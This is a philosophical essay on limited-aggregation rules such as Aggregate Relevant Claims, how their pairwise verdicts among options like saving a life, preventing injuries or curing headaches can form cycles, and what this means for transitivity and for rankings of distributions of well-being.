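# Cyclic and menu-dependent choice in pairwise-claims rules, and whether an agent can optimize by them

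## What is a pairwise-claims rule, and what does it choose between two options?

A pairwise-claims rule is a principle in distributive ethics, the study of how benefits and burdens should be shared among people. It addresses whom to help when not everyone can be helped, and one person stands to lose a great deal while many others each stand to lose less. Under such a rule, the smaller losses can together outweigh the large one, but only if each is close enough to it in seriousness. The rule gives a definite answer between two options. With three or more, its pairwise answers can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. Critics have argued that this violates basic principles of rational choice. Whether an agent could optimize by such a rule depends on how much of that criticism is correct.

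### Two judgments about saving a life

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve (2015) starts with a public health manager whose fixed budget will pay for exactly one programme. The manager can either save one young adult from dying of appendicitis or prevent some number of young adults from becoming paraplegic. Voorhoeve thinks that if this number is large enough, the manager should prevent the paraplegias and let the one person die. If the second programme would instead prevent mild headaches, each lasting a day, he thinks no number would be large enough.

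Many people find both answers natural, but the best-known theories of distributive justice cannot support both. Utilitarianism, on which one should produce the greatest total well-being, implies a yes to both questions, because enough small benefits add up to more than any fixed large one. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, but the weight is finite, so the answer to both questions is still yes, with larger numbers required. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) give the example of a chronic ailment so mild that each year with it costs a person a thousandth of a year of healthy life. If the ailment lasts from the age of twenty to eighty, a utilitarian will let 1,000 cases outweigh the death of one twenty-year-old who would otherwise have lived to eighty in good health. A Norwegian government committee has proposed giving triple weight to benefits for the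 most severely burdened patients, which raises the number to 3,000 cases. Maximin, the principle that one should always improve the position of the worst off as far as possible, implies a no to both questions, so it would require saving one life even if that left any number of people paraplegic.

Several philosophers had defended something between these positions before Voorhoeve did. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, traces the idea to T. M. Scanlon, who held that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, and to Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some losses are too small to affect a decision when others have far more at stake. Tomlin calls this family of views the Relevance View, while Brown (2020), in *Is close enough good enough?*, calls it the Close Enough View. Most of its defenders use it to explain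 whom we ought to save. Larry Temkin's version is about which outcomes are better. That is a stronger thesis, because someone can think it would be wrong to cure the headaches without thinking that the world would be worse if we did.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

The best developed rule of this kind is Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), which Voorhoeve set out and defended in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). ARC has five clauses.

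1. Each person whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and stronger the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

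The third clause combines two considerations without ranking either above the other. A large gain for someone moderately well off can give rise to a stronger claim than a small gain for someone worse off, so the strongest claim does not always belong to the person who would end up worst off. ARC can therefore differ from maximin even when only one person is on each side. Kirsten Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, follows Brown in writing the strength of a claim as f(well-being if helped) minus f(well-being if not), where f always increases, but more slowly at higher levels of well-being. A gain of ten units from a low starting point then yields a stronger claim than the same gain from a high one.

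Most of the philosophical argument concerns the fourth clause. Voorhoeve starts with two ways of giving everyone's life equal importance, both taken from Thomas Nagel. The first adds up people's claims, so two claims of a given strength matter twice as much as one. The second takes the separateness of persons seriously and compares competing claims one to one, so the stronger claim always wins and the number of claims on each side never matters. ARC compromises between the two by adding only claims that do not fall too far short of the strongest one.

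Voorhoeve holds that a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if a person with the weaker claim could permissibly put it before a stranger's stronger claim. This test uses the common view that people may favour themselves to some extent. Suppose a person faces paraplegia and a stranger faces a fatal illness, both from natural causes, and the person can cure only one of the two. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but the person may cure himself. Voorhoeve infers that a claim to be spared paraplegia is relevant to a claim to life. If the person could instead either prevent his own headache or save the stranger, he would have to save the stranger, even after allowing for as much self-concern as morality permits. The headache claim is therefore irrelevant, and it remains so if a million people have the same claim, because each of them, asked separately, would have to give way. Voorhoeve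 describes this as sympathy in a moralized sense borrowed from Adam Smith, in which one takes up the other person's position with the desires that person ought to have, whatever she in fact feels.

John Halstead objects that anyone can make two conflicting approaches consistent by adjusting them, and that the adjustments are ad hoc unless something other than the two original judgments supports them. Voorhoeve replies that the judgments may support the principle, as in any attempt to bring principles and cases into line, and that one-to-one comparison already distinguishes claims one could press from claims one could not. The reply has some force, because the test rests on convictions about self-sacrifice that people hold for reasons unconnected with adding up headaches. But the test does not set a precise threshold for relevance. For many injuries between a headache and paraplegia, it is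 unclear whether a person may put avoiding the injury herself before saving a stranger's life, and so it is equally unclear whether the injury is relevant.

Voorhoeve restricts the rule to simple cases in which the chooser knows the outcome of each option for certain and the harms arise naturally. Under each option, each person ends up at either the best or the worst level of well-being that the available options allow her. The claims in favor of any one option are either all relevant or all irrelevant.

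These restrictions hide some difficulties. Suppose that a person could end up in perfect health, with a headache or dead, depending on the option. Mann asks whether choosing the option that leaves her in perfect health satisfies a claim against death or a claim against a headache. This question cannot arise with only two levels. Tomlin describes a different problem with mixed groups. Suppose that one group contains some people who face death and some who face a mild impairment, while everyone in the other group faces a severe impairment. Suppose too that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death. On one reading of the fourth clause, the mildly impaired people's claims count because they compete only with those of the severely impaired. On another reading, claims must be relevant to the strongest claim anywhere in the choice, so the mildly impaired people's claims don't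 count, because others in their own group face death. Tomlin argues that both readings lead to unacceptable results. On the first, adding ten people with mild impairments to each side can add weight to only one side. Mann still prefers that reading. Tomlin also points out that a rule for uniform groups alone would have little practical use, since even people with the same disease suffer from it to different degrees.

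### Who shares the judgments

Much of the case for ARC rests on the appeal of its verdicts, so it matters how many people accept them. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, from a 2015 master's dissertation by K. Rueger at the London School of Economics, which asked the paraplegia and headache questions directly. The survey found that 63.9 percent gave both answers that ARC implies. Another 31.2 percent answered no to both questions, as maximin implies, and only 4.1 percent answered yes to both. The remaining 0.8 percent would let headaches but not paraplegias outweigh a life. The respondents were mainly philosophy students at the School and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, and they chose to take part. Voorhoeve suspects that people with an interest in the topic were overrepresented.

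A later study suggests that the true share in the general population is lower. Luptakova and Voorhoeve questioned 389 people from a paid panel chosen to resemble the population of the United Kingdom. Participants imagined advising a health director on whether to fund a cure for a fatal immune disorder or a cure for a less serious condition, which was paraplegia in one scenario and a mildly uncomfortable nail disease in the other. They first said which programme they would fund if each cured 100 people. Those who chose the fatal disorder then said how many people the other programme would have to cure for the two to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough. In the nail disease scenario 71 percent said no number would be enough, against 13 percent in the paraplegia scenario. A third of the participants gave a full pattern of answers that fits limited aggregation, or a quarter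 under a stricter classification. The answers of about one in ten fitted utilitarianism or a related view, and those of 12 percent fitted leximin, a refinement of maximin that gives priority to the second worst off once the worst off are as well off as possible.

That makes limited aggregation the most common of the recognized positions, though well short of a majority. The answers of 44 percent of participants fit none of these positions, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 fatal cases and curing 100 cases of paraplegia. The design also could not distinguish ARC from a rival form of limited aggregation, which holds that any gain below some fixed level of well-being beats every gain above it.

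Public policy offers rougher evidence. Daniel Hausman objects that health systems everywhere spend money on minor ailments that could have gone to saving lives, and that few people complain. Voorhoeve answers that minor ailments sometimes become dangerous, and that citizens may be willing to pay more into a system that also covers them, in which case covering them takes no money from treating serious ones. He points instead to Oregon, where the public was outraged in 1990 when officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness. The outrage fits ARC, but it fits a prioritarian view with heavy weights equally well, because someone who thinks that enough capped teeth could outweigh a life, but that the officials set the number too low, would also have been angry.

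### One life against a million headaches

Mann discusses an example with three options, from which the chooser can take only one:

| Option | What it does | Strength of each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Life | saves one person from death | 100 |
| Injuries | saves 100 people from serious injury | 10 |
| Headaches | saves 1,000,000 people from a headache | 0.1 |

Mann stipulates which claims are relevant to which but does not set the threshold for relevance. To make the arithmetic definite, suppose that a claim counts if it is at least 1/100 as strong as the strongest claim it competes with.

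Take a choice between Life and Headaches alone. The strongest claim that competes with a headache is the claim to life, at 100, so a headache claim would need a strength of at least 1 to count. It has a strength of 0.1, a tenth of what it needs. The comparison is therefore

Life: 1 × 100 = 100

Headaches: 1,000,000 × 0 = 0

and ARC selects Life. Without the relevance clause the headaches would come to 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100,000 and win by a factor of a thousand; 1,000 headaches would already have been enough for a tie. With the clause in place, a billion headaches would make no difference. Mann explains this by distinguishing a reason that loses to a stronger one from a reason that a stronger claim disables. The headaches do not lose a contest of weight with the life. Set against a life, they have no weight at all, though the same headaches may count in full against a smaller loss.

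With a threshold like this, a small change in the strength of claims can decide whether they count at all. If each of the million people faced a complaint of strength 1, their claims would add up to 1,000,000, ten thousand times the claim to life, but at strength 0.99 none of them would count. Alec Walen has proposed a smoother version, in which a claim gradually loses weight as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim widens, and reaches zero only at the threshold. Mann holds that her arguments about choices among three or more options also apply to Walen's version, so the abrupt cut-off is not what makes those choices hard.

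### Menus, choice functions and rankings

Critics and defenders of these rules use terms from choice theory, the formal study of choosing. A menu is the set of options available on some occasion, such as {Life, Headaches}. A choice function assigns to every menu the option or options that one may choose from it. For {Life, Headaches}, ARC yields Life. A verdict like this, on a menu of exactly two options, is called a pairwise verdict.

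An option is Pareto-dominated if some other available option is better for at least one person and worse for no one. Curing only half of the million headaches would be Pareto-dominated if one could cure them all without making anyone worse off. Neither Life nor Headaches dominates the other, because the dying person does better under Life and the million do better under Headaches, so one has to weigh their claims to choose between the two options.

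A ranking compares options by a relation such as "at least as choiceworthy as". It is complete if the relation holds in at least one direction between any two options. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as choiceworthy as B and B is at least as choiceworthy as C, A is also at least as choiceworthy as C. A ranking with both properties orders the options from top to bottom, with ties allowed. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* defines optimizing as choosing an option that is at least as good as every other on the menu. People usually understand this as choosing the top of a complete, transitive ranking, because such a ranking guarantees that every finite menu has a top, and the same ranking then works for all menus. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, options also need such a ranking before they can be scored so that a higher number always marks a better option.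 Without such scores, an optimizer has no quantity to maximize.

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha, requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Anyone who always chooses from the top of one fixed ranking satisfies it. For example, the tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class. Sen's property beta covers ties. If two options are both choosable from a small menu, then on any larger menu that contains them, either both are choosable or neither is. Gray gives the theorem that choices satisfy both alpha and beta exactly when they reveal an underlying preference relation. A rule can violate contraction consistency only where there are at least three options, because removing one option from a menu of two leaves only the other.

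## Why do the pairwise verdicts run in a circle?

Adding Injuries to a choice between Life and Headaches makes three pairs of options to compare. The threshold for relevance is again 1/100.

| Pair | Weaker claim as a share of the stronger | Does the weaker claim count? | Totals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries and Life | 10/100 = 1/10 | yes | 1,000 to 100 | Injuries |
| Headaches and Injuries | 0.1/10 = 1/100 | yes, just | 100,000 to 1,000 | Headaches |
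| Life and Headaches | 0.1/100 = 1/1,000 | no | 100 to 0 | Life |

Injuries beats Life, Headaches beats Injuries, and Life beats Headaches. The verdicts run in a circle because the million headaches count for 100,000 against Injuries but for nothing against Life. A utilitarian would count them as 100,000 in both comparisons, and the totals of 100 for Life, 1,000 for Injuries and 100,000 for Headaches would then put the three options in a single order.

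The verdicts form a cycle because a claim can be relevant to the next stronger claim without being relevant to the strongest. An injury claim is a tenth as strong as the claim to life, and a headache claim is a hundredth as strong as an injury claim. Both ratios are within the threshold for relevance, but they multiply, so a headache claim is only a thousandth as strong as the claim to life, which is too weak to be relevant to it.

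### Any long enough chain of claims

A cycle can be built from any series of claims with strengths s₁ > s₂ > … > sₘ in which each claim is relevant to the one before it and the last is irrelevant to the first. Let the first option satisfy one claim of strength s₁, and let the second satisfy n₂ claims of strength s₂, with n₂ large enough that n₂ × s₂ > s₁. Each later option satisfies enough claims of the next strength for their total to exceed the previous option's total. This is always possible because a relevant claim has some fixed positive weight, and enough of these will exceed any finite sum. Each option therefore beats the one before it, but the last loses to the first, however many people it helps, because its claims have no weight against the first claim.

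In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) describes a series of this kind that starts with curing one young person of a terminal illness. The next option cures a larger number of people of something slightly less bad, such as quadriplegia, and the series continues down to curing a very large number of headaches. Given a connecting series of claims like this, anyone who accepts the two judgments behind ARC ends up with a cycle.

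With a stricter threshold, three options may be too few to form a cycle. If a claim had to be at least 1/20 as strong as its strongest competitor, only claims of 5 or more would be relevant to a life, and headaches would be relevant only to claims of 2 or less, so no single kind of injury could meet both conditions. Suppose a fourth option would spare 10,000 people a sprain, and each of them has a claim of strength 1. The totals for Life, Injuries, Sprains and Headaches are then 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Each claim is a tenth as strong as the one before it, and headaches still count for nothing against a life, so the four options form a cycle.

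As Mann points out, no connecting series exists if claims fall into separate categories and no number of claims from a lower category can outweigh even one from a higher category. That would have to hold even for two almost indistinguishable claims on opposite sides of the boundary. Mann allows that such a view might avoid cycles but doubts it would still be a version of the Relevance View.

### What a cycle forces on any rule

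It seems reasonable never to choose an option when a more choiceworthy one is available. But when all three options are available, this principle forbids each of them. Voorhoeve calls such situations "dead ends" in decision-making. Derek Parfit thought this a serious problem for views that rely on relevance. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, replies that how serious the problem is depends partly on whether there can be moral dilemmas, in which whatever one does is wrong.

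Cycles also undermine an ordinary way of making decisions. Temkin's article *Rethinking the Good* (2014), which condenses his 2012 book of the same name, describes a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars. She compares two, discards the loser, compares the winner with a third, and continues until she reaches a decision after six comparisons. This works only if a discarded car could not have beaten a later winner. With Life, Injuries and Headaches, the result depends entirely on the order of comparison, because the option left out of the first comparison always wins. If she compares Life with Injuries first, Injuries wins but then loses to Headaches. If she starts with Injuries and Headaches, Life wins in the end, and if she starts with Headaches and Life, Injuries does.

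Suppose a rule permits at least one option from every menu, and from any menu of two permits only the winner of the pairwise verdict. If A, B and C form a cycle with no ties, the rule must violate contraction consistency.

Let X be any option that the rule permits from {A, B, C}. Since the three options form a cycle, one of the other two, Y, beats X in a pairwise verdict. When the menu is just {X, Y}, the rule permits only Y. So the rule permits X from the larger menu but forbids it from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency.

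In the example, a rule that permits Injuries from the full menu must switch to Headaches when Life is removed. ARC makes this switch, because on the full menu the claim to life makes the headaches irrelevant, and the totals are 1,000 for Injuries, 100 for Life and 0 for Headaches. Similarly, a rule that permits Life must switch to Injuries when Headaches is removed, and a rule that permits Headaches must switch to Life when Injuries is removed. A rule that permits all three must also change its verdicts, because each option is forbidden on one of the smaller menus. The same is true of longer cycles, because some other option beats whichever one the rule permits, and removing the rest leaves a pair in which the permitted option is forbidden.

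The proof makes no assumptions about claims or relevance, so refining the relevance test cannot avoid the result while the cycle remains. Liao and Lim list transitivity and contraction consistency among the principles that critics say limited aggregation violates. A rule with cyclic pairwise verdicts violates the first, and it also violates the second if it permits at least one option from every menu. Its defender could accept that some menus contain no permissible option, or give up one of the verdicts in favour of a ranking without cycles. Someone who keeps all three verdicts and still wants an answer from the full menu has to let the choice depend on which options are available, and can only decide where that dependence enters.

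### Whether "better than" can run in a circle

Philosophers disagree about what is cyclic here. Temkin thinks the relation "better than, all things considered" may itself not be transitive. For many years he has asked lecture audiences two questions. The first is whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain or a slightly milder pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. Nearly everyone chooses the shorter pain. The second is whether a very long life would be better with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, or with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone chooses the extra bite, however long the life is.

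These answers conflict if betterness is transitive. Starting from the torture, one can repeatedly make the pain slightly milder and much longer, until it is no worse at any moment than one extra bite a month. The usual answer to the first question implies that each change is for the worse, so the life with torture should be better than the life with the extra bite. Duration has the same role here as the number of people in ARC.

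Temkin estimates that well over 95 percent of the thousands of people he has asked gave the usual answer to each question. A far smaller share of participants in the British survey, a third, gave answers that fitted limited aggregation, but that survey was about trade-offs between different people, while Temkin's questions were about a single life. Lecture audiences are also a weaker guide to public opinion than a sample chosen to resemble the population.

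Temkin explains the pattern by contrasting two accounts of value. On the Internal Aspects View, the goodness of an outcome depends only on its own features, so one could in principle give it a numerical score without knowing the alternatives. Betterness would then be transitive because "has a higher score than" is transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter in assessing an outcome can change with the outcome it is compared to. A might then be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because different factors may matter in each comparison.

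In *Reply to Persson* (2014), Temkin traces the mosquito-bite case to principles with a limited scope. Multiplying a pain's intensity by its duration seems the right way to compare neighbours in the series, but not the two ends. ARC's relevance clause is limited in the same way, since it lets headaches count against Injuries but not against Life.

Temkin used to conclude that betterness is not transitive. He now makes the weaker claim that three attractive principles cannot all be true, and that any of them would be hard to give up. The first is transitivity. The second is that numbers or duration can outweigh a small difference in quality, and the third is that they cannot outweigh a very large one. In a review of *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut finds transitivity the most doubtful of the three if it is meant as a necessary truth, because the other two are only claims that some trade-offs are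 desirable and some are not.

Temkin's series of tiny steps resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair at a time seems to prove that a man with no hair is not bald. Kraut thinks Temkin successfully answers the worry that his argument fails in the same way. That worry has even less force against Life, Injuries and Headaches, which are far apart and have definite strengths.

John Broome denies that betterness can be cyclic. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he takes transitivity to be a principle of logic that holds for every comparative, including "better than". If one patch of colour is redder than a second, and the second is redder than a third, then the first is redder than the third. Hard comparisons don't violate this principle. There may be no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge, but transitivity applies only when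 one thing is more impressive than a second and the second is more impressive than a third.

If Broome is right, the three pairwise verdicts cannot all be true as claims about which outcome is better. Either one of them is mistaken or they are about something other than betterness, and logic does not settle which.

Temkin accepts that people may use "better" so that it is transitive by definition. In the sense he thinks matters more, A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank A as more desirable. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are like, which the meaning of a word cannot determine. This is a fair reply to an argument from meaning alone, but it does not show that reasons form cycles. Temkin's evidence that they do consists of the same judgments his opponents would revise.

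Some relations can be cyclic. Kraut imagines a league of three baseball teams in which A always beats B through better pitching, B always beats C through better batting, and C always beats A through better strategy. Kraut takes this as a reason to think that "is a better team than" could be cyclic too, which Broome's principle rules out. Whether or not Kraut is right about that, "beats" is cyclic in this league. "Ought to be chosen when these are the only two options" looks more like "beats" than like "redder than".

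### Verdicts about what to choose

ARC is a rule about what to choose, and Voorhoeve argues that its cycles need not threaten the transitivity of betterness. He cites Frances Kamm's suggestion that it would be disrespectful to a dying person to spare billions of others a very slight impairment instead of saving him, when he has so much more at stake. On this reading, the reason for saving him is respect rather than the goodness of the outcome. All the outcomes could be ranked transitively by goodness, and respect for the dying person would sometimes require an agent to choose a worse one.

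This keeps betterness free of cycles but doesn't solve the agent's problem, because the proof about contraction consistency concerned only which options a rule permits. An agent who thinks that curing the headaches would be better, but that it would be wrong when someone is dying, still has cyclic verdicts about what to do.

Daniel Hausman holds that transitivity is a condition on preferences over a single set of alternatives, so it does not constrain how someone's preferences between apple and blueberry pie relate to her preferences when cherry pie is also available. Kelleher quotes this against the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who had described verdicts like these as a kind of intransitivity in what we ought to do. Hausman's point applies to choices as well. The three pairwise verdicts come from three different menus, so on this view they cannot violate transitivity. ARC's rankings, for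 example, are transitive within each menu but differ between menus. On the full menu, its totals rank Injuries above Life and Life above Headaches, while on the menu {Injuries, Headaches} they rank Headaches first.

A critic needs a further assumption to combine the verdicts into one intransitive ranking. Hausman's chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists this assumption separately from transitivity, as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that an agent who prefers x when only x and y are available not prefer y when the set is larger, and that an agent who prefers x in a larger set not prefer y when only the two remain. The second half of this condition is close to contraction consistency. Hausman's point therefore shows that the charge against ARC is misnamed, but it does not answer the charge.

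Voorhoeve has another reply, for people who do want ARC's choices to follow the goodness of outcomes. He includes in the description of each option whether its claims are relevant. Curing headaches when the alternative is treating injuries then differs from curing headaches when someone could be saved from death. The order from best to worst is

Headaches (relevant), Injuries, Life, Headaches (irrelevant)

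and it contains no cycle. Temkin objects that transitivity loses much of its use this way, because it no longer lets us find the best option by comparing fixed alternatives two at a time. Voorhoeve answers that the main purpose of transitivity is to prevent dead ends, which the new order does. He adds that pairwise comparison still works once the full menu has settled which claims are relevant.

Redescribing outcomes can remove any cycle, which is a problem because transitivity then rules nothing out. In an example from Hausman's chapter, Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer intransitive. Broome's remedy is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Voorhoeve's order passes this test only if a difference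 in a claim's relevance is a difference of this kind.

### Cycles without changing values

In both Temkin's explanation and Voorhoeve's redescription, something about an option depends on its alternatives. Muñoz (2022) shows in *Sources of transitivity* that a cycle can arise even without this dependence. When Temkin argues from fixed scores to transitivity, he assumes that each score is a single number, or at least that scores can be ordered as numbers can. Scores with several parts may not have such an ordering.

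Muñoz's example is based on Condorcet's voting paradox. Three people must all have the same snack, and the numbers measure how good each snack would be for each person.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Adding up the columns gives 11, 7 and 3, so apples come first and cherries last. Suppose instead that one snack is better than another if it is better for most of the people. Apples are better than bananas for Alan and Chico, bananas are better than cherries for Alan and Betty, and cherries are better than apples for Betty and Chico. The numbers are the same in every comparison, so the cycle comes entirely from combining them by majority.

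Muñoz does not recommend majority rule as an account of value, because it ignores how much better one option is than another for each person. Even if apples were a million times better for Alan, cherries would still beat them. Muñoz applies a more plausible rule to a series of ever larger and less happy populations. It ranks two populations by total well-being when their averages are close, and by average well-being when their averages are far apart.

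The same structure fits ARC's pairwise verdicts. Give each option two fixed numbers, the strength of its claims and their total:

Life: strength 100, total 100

Injuries: strength 10, total 1,000

Headaches: strength 0.1, total 100,000

If one option's claims are more than a hundred times as strong as the other's, that option wins. Otherwise the option with the larger total wins. This rule reproduces all three verdicts without changing any option's numbers. Muñoz says that a large gap in one dimension "screens off" the other. On this account, relieving a million headaches is just as good when someone is dying as when nobody is, but its goodness does not affect the comparison with saving a life.

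Temkin has doubted that fixed values could produce failures of transitivity. Replying to Ingmar Persson, who had defended the idea, he argues that if X and Z differ in value, Y can equal one of them in value but not both. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out Muñoz's example, because no two of the snacks have the same score. The cycle comes from the rule for deciding which of two different scores is higher. Temkin also wrote that he would welcome a successful account of this kind, since it would give people another reason to rethink transitivity.

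Muñoz concedes that the disagreement may be partly about notation. If a theory of value consists only of its verdicts about which things are at least as good as which, a theory with fixed scores and a theory with shifting values are the same whenever their verdicts agree. Muñoz suspects that there is more to value than that, and prefers fixed scores because they keep a separate place for each way a thing can be good. On either account, a single fixed number for each option cannot reproduce the three verdicts, because Life's number would have to be higher than Headaches', Headaches' higher than Injuries', and Injuries' higher than Life's.

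## Could a ranking without cycles keep the same judgments?

No ranking can keep all three verdicts, but one might still keep the two convictions behind them: that enough smaller losses can outweigh a larger one, and that no number of trivial losses can. Economists have tested whether these convictions are consistent by stating each as a condition on how to rank distributions of well-being. A distribution such as (3, 8, 8) lists how well off each person is.

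### The two tyrannies

Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden posed the problem as a dilemma in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Under the tyranny of aggregation, a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Anyone who rejects this, and who thinks a ranking should stay the same when every person is copied the same number of times, has to accept maximin. Under maximin, a tiny gain to the worst off justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people, which is the tyranny of non-aggregation.

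The assumption about copying, called replication invariance, seems the easiest to give up. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, revised January 2025), Norihito Sakamoto, an economist at Tokyo University of Science, examines how much dropping it would help. The paper uses the following conditions, where uᵢ is person i's well-being in distribution u, and u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v.

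- *Weak Pareto.* If uᵢ > vᵢ for every person i, then u is better than v.
- *Minimal non-aggregation.* There are a poverty level θₚ, a higher affluence level θᵣ and amounts α > β > 0 such that v ≽ u whenever moving from u to v gives the worst-off person at least α and costs the best-off people at most β each, however many of them there are. After her gain the worst-off person must still be worst off and no higher than θₚ. The best-off people must start at θᵣ or above and remain best off.
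- *Quantitative aggregation.* There are a number m and amounts γ > δ > 0 such that v ≽ u whenever moving from u to v costs one person at most δ and gives m or more others at least γ each.
- *Ratio aggregation.* This is the same, except that the gainers must make up at least a share λ of the population.
- *Replication invariance.* For every whole number k, u ≽ v exactly when k∗u ≽ k∗v, where k∗u contains k copies of each person in u.

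By Sakamoto's Proposition 1, no quasi-ordering satisfies weak Pareto, quantitative aggregation and minimal non-aggregation together. A quasi-ordering is a transitive relation in which everything is at least as good as itself, but some pairs may be unranked.

An example with 22 people shows why. The poverty level is 20 and the affluence level is 80. One poor person is at 10 and 21 rich people are at 100. Suppose that a gain of 2 for the poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for each rich person, however many there are (α = 2, β = 1), and that a gain of 2 for each of three people outweighs a loss of 1 for one person (m = 3, γ = 2, δ = 1).

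| | Poor person | Each rich person |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 |
| After three transfers to the poor person | 16 | 97 |
| After seven transfers back | 9 | 99 |

1. Give the poor person 2 and take 1 from every rich person. By minimal non-aggregation, the result is at least as good as the start. Two more transfers of this kind lead to the second row.
2. Take 1 from the poor person and give 2 to three of the rich people. By quantitative aggregation, the result is at least as good as the second row. Six more transfers, each to a different three, lead to the third row.
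3. By transitivity, the third row is at least as good as the start.
4. Everyone is worse off in the third row than at the start, so by weak Pareto the start is better. This contradicts step 3.

Other values of α, β, γ, δ and m change only the numbers needed. Each rich person must first lose more than γ, and there must then be enough groups of m rich people for the poor person to lose more than she gained. Sakamoto's proof makes several equally poor people better off one after another. The axiom as written does not allow this, because the gainer must be worst off even after her gain. Using a single poor person avoids the problem.

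ARC's pairwise verdicts satisfy all three conditions if the strength of a claim equals the size of the gain at stake and β is less than a hundredth of α. The theorem then gives another proof that these verdicts are not transitive. This proof needs no intermediate harm, such as a serious injury, because the same people's small gains and losses add up over the steps.

### Leaving some options unranked

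Proposition 1 holds even if some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Its proof uses only comparisons that the axioms require, so calling one of those pairs incomparable means rejecting the axiom that ranks it.

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne reach a similar result without assuming transitivity. They make the weaker assumption that "better than" has no cycles. In their example, 100 poor people are at 0 and 400 rich people are at 200. Raising one poor person to 3 while each rich person loses 1 makes things better, so 100 such changes lead to a better distribution, with the poor at 3 and the rich at 100. But a modest aggregation principle implies that, for one poor person and four rich people, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). By replication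 invariance, the same ranking holds for 100 copies of each, which are the first and last distributions in the series. The first is therefore better than the last, which completes a cycle. Sakamoto's proof does not need replication invariance.

Incomparability would also do little to help someone who thinks we should save the dying person. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) considers a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by the goodness of their outcomes) who says that a death and a vast number of headaches are incomparable. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then allowing the death and allowing the headaches are both wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, then both are permissible, so neither standard requires saving the life.

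### What a ranking can keep

Ratio aggregation makes a ranking possible by requiring a larger group of gainers. Suppose half the population, 11 of 22 people, has to gain each time. The 21 rich people lost 63 units in total on the way to the second row. Two transfers back return 44 of those units and take only 2 of the 6 units the poor person gained. A third would leave the rich with more in total than they had at the start, so the transfers in the proof cannot make everyone worse off.

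Sakamoto proves that some complete ranking satisfies both ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation, along with three standard conditions: that it does not matter who is who, that a gain to one person at no one's expense is an improvement, and that an equalizing transfer never makes things worse. The proof assumes α = γ and β = δ. The ranking scores each distribution by

V(u) = w × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − w) × (average well-being),

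where θ is a poverty line and the weight w, between 0 and 1, may vary with the size of the population. For a population of n, a unit of well-being below the line counts 1 + wn/(1 − w) times as much as a unit above it.

In the population of 22, setting w at 0.4 makes one unit for the poor person worth about 16 units for a rich person. Her gain of 2 is then worth about 31, which outweighs a loss of 1 for each of the 21 rich people. Gains of 2 for three rich people total only 6 and cannot outweigh a loss of 1 for her, so the ranking violates quantitative aggregation. It takes gains of 2 for more rich people to outweigh that loss, and eleven are enough because their gains total 22.

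The ranking protects the poor person from any number of small losses because her weight grows with the population. If we add 22 people whom neither option affects and keep w at 0.4, a unit for the poor person becomes worth about 30, and the eleven gains of 2 no longer outweigh her loss. So although the verdict between two options no longer depends on what else is on the menu, it can now depend on how many unaffected people exist.

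Weighting people by position has a similar effect. The geometric Gini ordering gives the best-off person a weight of 1, the next 2, then 4, and so on, so the worst-off person's weight exceeds all the others combined. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that it ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Sakamoto proves that a wider family of such rankings violates ratio aggregation once the population is large enough. One of them, with weights that shrink by about 1 percent at each position up from the worst off, ranks a million people at 100 above a distribution with one person at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300.

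Someone unwilling to give up replication invariance can limit aggregation instead. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe rankings that first minimize the total shortfall below a poverty line and use well-being above the line only to break ties. These rankings add up gains and losses among the poor. But they also imply that it is better to bring everyone else down from affluence to the line if this gives one person just below it a very small benefit.

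### Life, Injuries and Headaches in order

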